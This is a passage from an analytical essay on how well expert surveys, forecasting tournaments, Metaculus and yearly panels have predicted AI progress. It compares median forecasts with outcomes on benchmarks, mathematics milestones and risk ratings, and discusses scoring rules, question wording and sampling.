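|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the HLMI and occupations forecasts was 69 years in 2023 and more than 60 in every wave. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know why, but their preprint offers some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question begins with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who get the occupations question first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they think would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may lead them to give later dates. They may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

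The choice between naming years and naming probabilities has a large effect too. These are median answers from 2023, before any curve fitting:

| | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The HLMI forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while those who named probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. After curve fitting, the HLMI date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and the organizers say they don't know which format is more accurate.

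The survey also provides a third way to estimate a date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their own area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. At a constant pace, an area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 years. The median projection was 19 years, near the HLMI answer and far below the 93 years that the pooled occupations answer implied.

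Adamczewski treats the tasks and occupations questions as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. With median pooling, the combined forecast is a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These pooled figures don't show how widely respondents disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski also found seven papers that cited the 2023 results with a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the earlier HLMI figure, and one gave both the HLMI and occupations figures.

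The dates also move abruptly between waves. The HLMI date came forward by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023. The change of sample doesn't explain the jump, because authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys and most likely changed people's minds. Yet for the 32 concrete tasks in both surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the dates moved later. Researchers who had really rethought the pace of AI would presumably have changed their task dates as well.

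This sensitivity to wording makes it risky to compare the survey with others. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) mentions a 2019 follow-up by other researchers, who reworded or altered many of the questions. A difference between the follow-up's dates and those in the table could come from the new wording alone.

### Scoring the milestones

The forecast dates for HLMI are decades away, but many of the dates for specific tasks have passed. Alexander scored the task forecasts in 2023, with a small group of judges deciding when AI had first reached each of the 32 milestones that appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The table lists ten of these milestones, with each survey's median forecast of the year when AI would have an even chance of reaching them.

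| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Achieved, per Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
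| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander judged the 2016 answers "just right". Six milestones came earlier than the median date and six came later, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range the experts had considered likely. The 2022 answers were far less accurate. Nine milestones came early and none came on time or late, and eight of them arrived before the date by which the experts had given them a 10% chance.

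AI had already reached some of the nine milestones before the 2022 survey. An AI system called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, and by 2021 systems could group unfamiliar images and write simple Python. The organizers kept these milestones so that the survey waves would match, and the median respondent still put them three to five years away. Perhaps respondents thought they had misunderstood the questions, since people don't expect a survey to ask when a past event will happen. Alexander tests this explanation on five milestones that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had no reason to find those questions odd, but they still put the milestones four to ten years away.

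The contrast between the two surveys is partly due to when they were graded. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late in 2023. The count of nine early and none late therefore overstates a real bias. If the 10% dates had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would ever have been reached before them, but eight were within a year. However, five of the nine early arrivals came from a single system, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

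The grades are also a matter of judgment. Alexander marks two milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from a video, as achieved in the table for 2016 but not in the table for 2022.

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper covered the same surveys on the blog Planned Obsolescence and concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. This appears to conflict with Alexander's conclusion because the two analyses use different evidence. Alexander compares median dates with outcomes and checks whether the errors are mostly in one direction. Cotra and Piper rely mainly on contests to forecast benchmark scores, and on remarks by researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who told a Senate committee that the leap had surprised him and many others. On the milestones, they agree with Alexander that the 2016 answers were reasonably well calibrated and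 the 2022 answers too slow.

In the 2016 survey, experts expected games and robotics to advance faster than they did, and language and programming to advance more slowly. These errors cancelled out in Alexander's totals. Someone who had used the survey to decide whether to worry first about warehouse workers or programmers would have got the order wrong. For the 2022 survey, Alexander estimates that the correlation between the order in which experts expected milestones to be reached and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

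Alexander suspects that the 2022 forecasts were much worse than the 2016 ones because respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, such as five years for something hard but not impossible, rather than predicting a date. The answers fit this. In the 2022 survey, 16 of the 32 median dates were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. In 2016, 15 were exactly ten years away. The dates slipped by a median of three years between the surveys. They would have slipped by six if respondents had given the same number of years both times, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. On this account, the 2016 panel looked accurate because medium-hard problems did take about five to ten years from 2016, while the 2022 panel gave similar answers when such problems were months away or already solved.

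### The forecasts about mathematics

Alexander could not grade the mathematics forecasts in 2023 because the predicted dates were too far in the future. The median date for AI to routinely and autonomously prove theorems that top journals would publish was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. In 2023 the organizers added a harder milestone, in which an AI system gets a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and solves one "without more input from humans". In their preprint, Grace and colleagues report pooled dates from the 2023 survey of 2045 for the publishable theorems and 2050 for the unsolved problem. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it did either.

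AI Impacts collected the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in 2026. It surveyed over 1,000 researchers, apparently 1,580 going by the title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median date for solving an unsolved problem was about 2054. Taken at face value, the date had moved back by about four years during a year of progress in AI, though the two figures may not come from identical calculations. It was still roughly 30 years away, which Alexander says is the distance forecasters like to give when they think something is hard but possible.

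It took less than two years. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946 (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described AI's autonomous contributions to research mathematics as significant. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The Navier-Stokes proof followed in September.

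By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. The researchers' median date was 28 years too late.

Whether the Navier-Stokes proof meets the survey's wording depends on how much OpenAI's staff guided the agents, because the survey rules out further human input. The unit distance result is more clearly autonomous, since Epoch AI gives it as an example of an autonomous contribution, but it is not one of the Millennium problems. The test is easier to pass because the survey counts a milestone as feasible once a leading lab could reach it within a year. Anything a lab did in September 2026 was therefore feasible some months earlier. Even on a strict reading, the milestone had been reached or was very close by then, whereas the median researcher had expected it in the 2050s.

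A median date of 2054 is compatible with some chance of arrival by 2026, because the pooled curves are wide. The 2023 curve for HLMI, for example, gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A single early arrival would be weak evidence against such a curve. But the theorem-proving dates were also far too late, unless one insists that the AI must think up the theorems too, and the misses on language in 2022 were in the same direction. The standing panel that answered a looser question about the Millennium problems eight months later was less far off, with a median probability of 60% by 2040.

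Todd made the same mistake as the researchers and gives two reasons for it. He did not expect AI to master Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, so quickly, and he assumed a wide gap between solving such problems and having new ideas. Many researchers in December 2024 may have made the same assumption, since their dates for a publishable theorem were decades later than their dates for the kind of contest mathematics that AI was starting to do well. They could not revise their answers as the evidence came in, and AI systems were already solving open problems by the time AI Impacts published the 2054 date.

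## Forecasting tournaments and crowd platforms

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest that paid forecasters for accuracy, which the 2023 AI Impacts survey did not do. His group wrote questions about four benchmarks and posted them on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. For each benchmark, 60 to 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table compares their combined point forecasts for June 30, 2022 with the results.

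| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognizing images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

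The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The record on MATH was 6.9% when they made their forecasts, and they expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. In the first year, the record came within two points of the 2025 forecast. Steinhardt, who organized the contest, had been surprised that the forecasters expected so much progress, so their forecasts were more accurate than his intuition, but both were far too low.

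The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose results came out on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have overestimated progress. A year later, though, the record was 69.6%, more than three times their forecast for 2023.

The forecasters may have done poorly because they had little incentive to try, or because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. The prizes came to $5,000 per benchmark over four years, or about $20 per person per question. Steinhardt had a partial check on both explanations. He had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with a tool that had no such limit. They gave only about a one in four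 chance that the score would pass 50.3% by 2026.

Forecasters who looked at early progress on other new benchmarks, as well as MATH's own short history, would have had reason to allow for a jump. For example, scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

### The second year, and experts who wrote numbers down

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts of MATH and MMLU results for June 2023, and later graded them against other forecasters' predictions in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the expected range. The Metaculus crowd gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly missed on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although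 Steinhardt estimated that combining two already public methods would have given 74.2%.

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. He was grading his own forecasts as well as the others', and on two questions. The tournament's questions were about 2024, so he didn't yet know the outcomes and judged its forecasters against the August 2023 Metaculus forecast instead.

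The ranking reversed Steinhardt's view of experts. After the first year he had guessed, mostly from conversations with colleagues, that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind. Yet the tournament's AI experts did better than its superforecasters. Steinhardt thinks part of the difference is effort, since the earlier opinions came up in hallway conversations and the later ones were numerical forecasts with some money at stake. Part may be selection, because experts who volunteer to register forecasts are probably more likely to be right. This is close to a direct comparison of structured and informal judgment within one profession, but nobody recorded the informal opinions.

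### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had a broader aim than predicting benchmarks. The institute wanted probabilities for human extinction and other catastrophes, and to see whether people who disagreed about them could change each other's minds. It recruited 169 people, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general.

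*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about the design. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, as did 19% of the superforecasters.

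The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team saw other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

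All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Together they wrote more than five million words explaining their answers. They typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), whereas the AI Impacts survey took a median of 16 minutes.

For the shorter-range questions, the organizers set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. Few people will work harder today for a payment in 2100, so for the long-range questions the organizers also asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded them for coming close. This method, called reciprocal scoring, relies on the target group being accurate, because the best guess at its answer is then also a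 good guess at the truth.

Karger's team tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public. A third had no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for matching superforecasters, which is reciprocal scoring. The two groups with rewards did about equally well, and both did better than the group without. The test used short-range questions, on which superforecasters have a good record. If the group being matched shares a mistaken view, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it.

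### The AI questions

By mid-2025 the organizers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (a total that apparently counts separately each date for which a question was asked). The Forecasting Research Institute graded them itself. The participants had made their final forecasts by October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. This is how much probability the two groups had given to what happened on four AI questions:

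| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad result, these probabilities give Brier scores of (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 for the superforecasters and (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 for the experts, where lower is better. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but not by enough to make their forecast useful.

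The three benchmark figures differ from the others because they appear to be the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50%, so the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was a good forecast.

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters gave the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500. But a better general-purpose model raises all the scores together. If a single cause decided all four outcomes, each group's probability for the set would be its lowest single forecast, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results therefore favor the experts by a factor somewhere between four and 65. The expert group was also small. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts nine AI experts on one question about advanced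 AI and five on another.

Participants did share information in the discussion stages. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored, which suggests that many of them hadn't heard of that result. They later raised their forecasts. One participant cited the first-year results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters as a group still underestimated progress.

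Some of the relevant information was not public. One person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament skipped the MMLU questions because they had learned the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before its release.

### Simple rules and the median

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappears, with superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

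The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. After four months of reading, writing and argument, individual forecasters, including superforecasters, were no more accurate than either algorithm. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

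Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is a move from the 50th to the 84th percentile of forecasters. There is weak evidence that the median forecast was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

Combining forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For an average, the gain has an exact formula. If N people forecast x₁ to x_N, their average is x̄ and the outcome is y, then

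(x̄ − y)² = (1/N) Σ(xᵢ − y)² − (1/N) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts. Medians don't follow this formula exactly but usually behave similarly. If three people forecast benchmark scores of 50, 65 and 80 and the actual score is 70, their squared errors average 175 and the variance is 150, so the average forecast of 65 has a squared error of 25. If they had instead forecast 35, 50 and 65, the variance would still be 150, but their squared errors would average 550, so the average forecast would have a squared error of 400.

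Combining forecasts removes the same amount of error in both cases. That is most of the error in the first case but about a quarter in the second, because all three people forecast too low. The AI questions look more like the second case. A larger or better-organized crowd would not have corrected the underestimate unless the new members had expected more from AI.

The trend rule has a weakness on these questions too, because its forecast can depend heavily on when the line is drawn. The MATH record had barely moved in the year before Minerva and then rose 43 points in one day, so a trend line drawn in the last week of June 2022 would have been very different from one drawn in the first week of July.

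By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Four AI outcomes are too few to show whether the AI experts knew something the superforecasters didn't or were just enthusiasts in a field that happened to speed up.

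### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The institute had hoped that accuracy on questions about 2024 would show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Accuracy on the resolved short-range questions had almost no relationship with how much people worried about AI. Its correlations with forecasts of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

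Part of the problem was the choice of questions. Avital Morris, who wrote up the lessons of the tournament with the institute, notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the short-range questions but disagreed sharply about the risks those questions were supposed to foreshadow. If both groups expect the same thing in 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which group is right about 2100. A follow-up project had 22 people look for better questions, each spending perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Half belonged to a group whose typical estimate of AI risk was 25%, and half to a group whose typical estimate was 0.1%. The best short-range question they could find would close only about one percentage point of the gap between the two groups by 2030.

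The debates also changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because nobody would be able to prove them wrong for decades. They note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Participants blamed the format. Replies in the comment threads sometimes took more than a week, and one superforecaster thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

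Hadshar's figures show that superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed after discussing when a single AI system would pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The median superforecaster ended at 2060 and the median expert at 2046. Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to one another, shrinking the spread of their answers by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among the experts grew by 35%.

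The long-range answers also depended on wording, as they did in the surveys of AI researchers. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In a questionnaire after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The questionnaire used a stricter definition, which required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or something equally transformative, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a probability 7.5 points lower for a date 20 years later.

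### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts for as long as a question is open, whereas a tournament's forecasts become outdated after it closes. Metaculus publishes two combined forecasts. The community prediction is a median weighted by the age of each forecast. The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to forecasters with good track records and then extremizes the result, moving probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

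In May 2023, after critics described its AI forecasts as close to chance, Metaculus (2023) published an analysis of its own record. It covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about quantities or dates. Lower scores are better:

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Quantities and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
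| Baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to quantities. A forecast of a quantity implies a probability F(x) that the outcome will be at most x, for every x. After rescaling the possible answers to run from 0 to 1, the score is

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

where o is the outcome and 1{o ≤ x} equals 1 if o is at most x and 0 otherwise. This is the average Brier score over all the yes-or-no questions of the form "will it be at most x?".

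Metaculus says the critics' figure of 0.237 for the yes-or-no questions came from a small subset of them. It also argues that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score on an event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the community was perfectly calibrated, its score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

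This comparison is fair evidence that the Metaculus community is not just guessing, but the baselines are very easy to beat. The baseline for yes-or-no questions is always saying 50%, and for quantities it is treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Someone who knew only that 30% of such questions resolve "yes" could say 30% every time and get a Brier score of 0.21, about the same as the community. Metaculus did not test its crowd against predictions of "no change" or a continued trend, which individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. The two results are therefore compatible, since a crowd can do much better than chance and still do no better than a trend line.

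Each score is also an average over the whole time a question was open, including the last weeks, when the answer may be nearly obvious. The community did worse further ahead. Its Brier score was 0.240 on 21 AI questions with a forecast from six months before resolution, and 0.254 on 13 with a forecast from a year before, no better than forecasting 50% every time. The Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records, scored 0.119 and 0.107 on the same questions. The weighting seems to have helped a great deal, though 13 questions are very few. On questions about quantities, the weighted forecast was slightly worse than the plain median. Metaculus's staff say that the community was overconfident on its worst AI questions, and extremizing made this worse.

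The direction of the crowd's errors seems to have changed over time. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) concluded that on one set of questions forecasters had been too confident and were surprised in both directions. According to Open Philanthropy (2023), a July 2021 review of 64 resolved questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. A year later the crowd underestimated progress. When Minerva's results came out, Metaculus's forecast for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad moved from about ten years away to about seven, but AI reached gold-medal level in three.

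The Metaculus crowd still expected faster progress than the tournament's forecasters did. On the day the tournament closed, the crowd expected a weaker version of general AI by 2028 and a stronger one by 2040. The tournament's test fell between the two in difficulty, so the crowd would presumably have expected AI to pass it in the 2030s, at least six years before the experts' median date and at least 20 years before the superforecasters'.

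## Standing panels and yearly forecasting surveys

Two newer projects collect forecasts repeatedly, unlike the 2022 tournament, which ran only once. AI Digest collects forecasts around the start of each year and scores them after the year ends. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sends new questions to the same people about once a month.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

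AI Digest's survey was open to anyone, and most of the 421 respondents had heard about it through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the combined forecast of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 was 2047. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The respondents already took fast progress seriously, so their forecasts test that outlook more than expert opinion in general.

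The table gives the median forecast for the end of 2025 and the outcome. Respondents could also add an 80% range, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
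| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

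The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because early and late respondents erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median from afterwards was about 10% above it. The 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, never measured more than about 19% for o3.

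On SWE-bench Verified, o3 raised the record to 71.7%. A forecast of no further change made then would have been 9 points too low, while the median forecast was 7 points too high. Some respondents had reasoned that scores saturate quickly once they start to climb, which is often true. Epoch AI still finds it puzzling that the score did not end nearer 90%.

The largest forecasting error on a benchmark was 20 points, on Cybench. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Many also guessed, reasonably but wrongly, that AI companies would be slow to publish high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

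Some of the outcomes are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and two strong competing models had not been tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so a score from December isn't quite comparable with one from January. A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the tasks' theoretical maximums, probably without checking the maximums.

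### Risk levels, and how wide the ranges were

Respondents also gave the probability that each rating under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would go up during 2025. OpenAI uses the framework to rate its models' dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. The last column shows the Brier score of the median forecast.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
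|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Three questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the forecasts were clearly less accurate than those on benchmarks, mostly because of the weapons question. A model could meet OpenAI's "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving real help to somebody with basic training in the field. Many respondents argued that current models couldn't do the first, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They paid less attention to the second, which GPT-5.2 seems to have done.

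Epoch AI points to another study from 2025 in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much language models would help people with biological work. The AI Digest respondents' error therefore can't be explained simply by their working in AI rather than biology.

The 80% ranges were more accurate than one might expect. In the pooled figures from the first table, about 81% of the ranges on the five benchmarks contained the outcome, compared with about 65% on revenue and public concern. There are two reasons for caution. Well under half of the respondents who answered a question gave a valid range for it, and they may have been the more careful ones. Also, all the revenue ranges are tested against the same outcome, so the 58% that contained it is closer to a measure of how many people foresaw a boom than to a calibration score.

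Overconfidence about AI was already a familiar complaint when the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini put a public forecasting quiz online in November 2024. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) observes that many people have very confident opinions about the future of AI and would have been equally confident five years earlier. Making them write down a range is a way to test whether that confidence is justified.

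### Short timelines, long timelines and the 2026 round

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Higher scores were better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups is tiny, and Epoch AI reports a p-value of 0.39.

An accurate benchmark forecast is not evidence for an early HLMI date if people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the survey group had a median HLMI date of 2030 and was about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that the world is on track for 2030. But a forecaster can expect scores to rise quickly and also think that scores are a poor guide to whether AI can replace human workers.

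The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, helped run the survey, and its staff also took part. Among those who chose to be named, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was 8th of the 138 who answered before o3. Their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. The same small organization supplied the grader and several of the higher-ranked forecasters, though none of this suggests that anyone manipulated the results.

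The 2026 round closed on January 25, 2026. It has questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI adds to what people can do). The questions cover the whole year, so the organizers can't finalize scores until the year ends.

### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The expert panel started in June 2025 with a different approach to recruitment. Murphy and colleagues wanted the people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and drew up lists in four fields: computer science, industry, economics and policy. They took names from sources such as highly cited papers, contributors to leading models, economics conferences on AI and the staff of think tanks, and added honorees from *TIME*'s lists of influential people in AI. The lists grew to about 4,000 names. By the end of the third survey, 339 experts had completed at least one:

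| Group | Participants | Usual time on one survey |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 44 minutes (all experts) |
| AI industry employees | 76 | |
| Economists | 68 | |
| Policy researchers | 119 | |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 90 minutes |
| Members of the US public | About 1,400 | 29 minutes |

Fewer than one in ten of the people on the lists took part, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Industry was the hardest field to recruit from, and only 20 panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when the panel began.

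The organizers compared participants with the people they had invited and found similar experience and citation counts. However, 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. The organizers correct for these differences by weighting responses. If a group makes up 28% of the sample but 14% of the invitation list, each member counts about half as much. They repeat the calculation over age, continent and other characteristics until the sample roughly matches the invitation list on all of them. Weighting barely changed the headline results, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how interested people were in forecasting.

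Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters get $1,000, with additional prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. Participation fell 23% between the first and second surveys and another 4% between the second and third.

For most quantities, panelists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The organizers fit a curve to each person's three numbers and average the curves, which allows them to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If expert i's curve has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, then the variance of the pooled curve is

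(1/N) Σσᵢ² + (1/N) Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is how unsure the experts are individually, and the second is how much they disagree with each other. Across all such questions, the first accounted for 49% of the variance and the second for 51%. For the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the pooled curve has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, or a variance of 484. Individual uncertainty accounts for 53% of that variance, so a typical expert's own curve has a standard deviation of about 16 points. Relying on any one expert instead of the panel would therefore hide about half of the uncertainty. The pooled curve describes the experts' opinions, but Murphy and colleagues warn that it isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, since averaging well-calibrated curves produces a miscalibrated one.

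### The dispute over the scenario question

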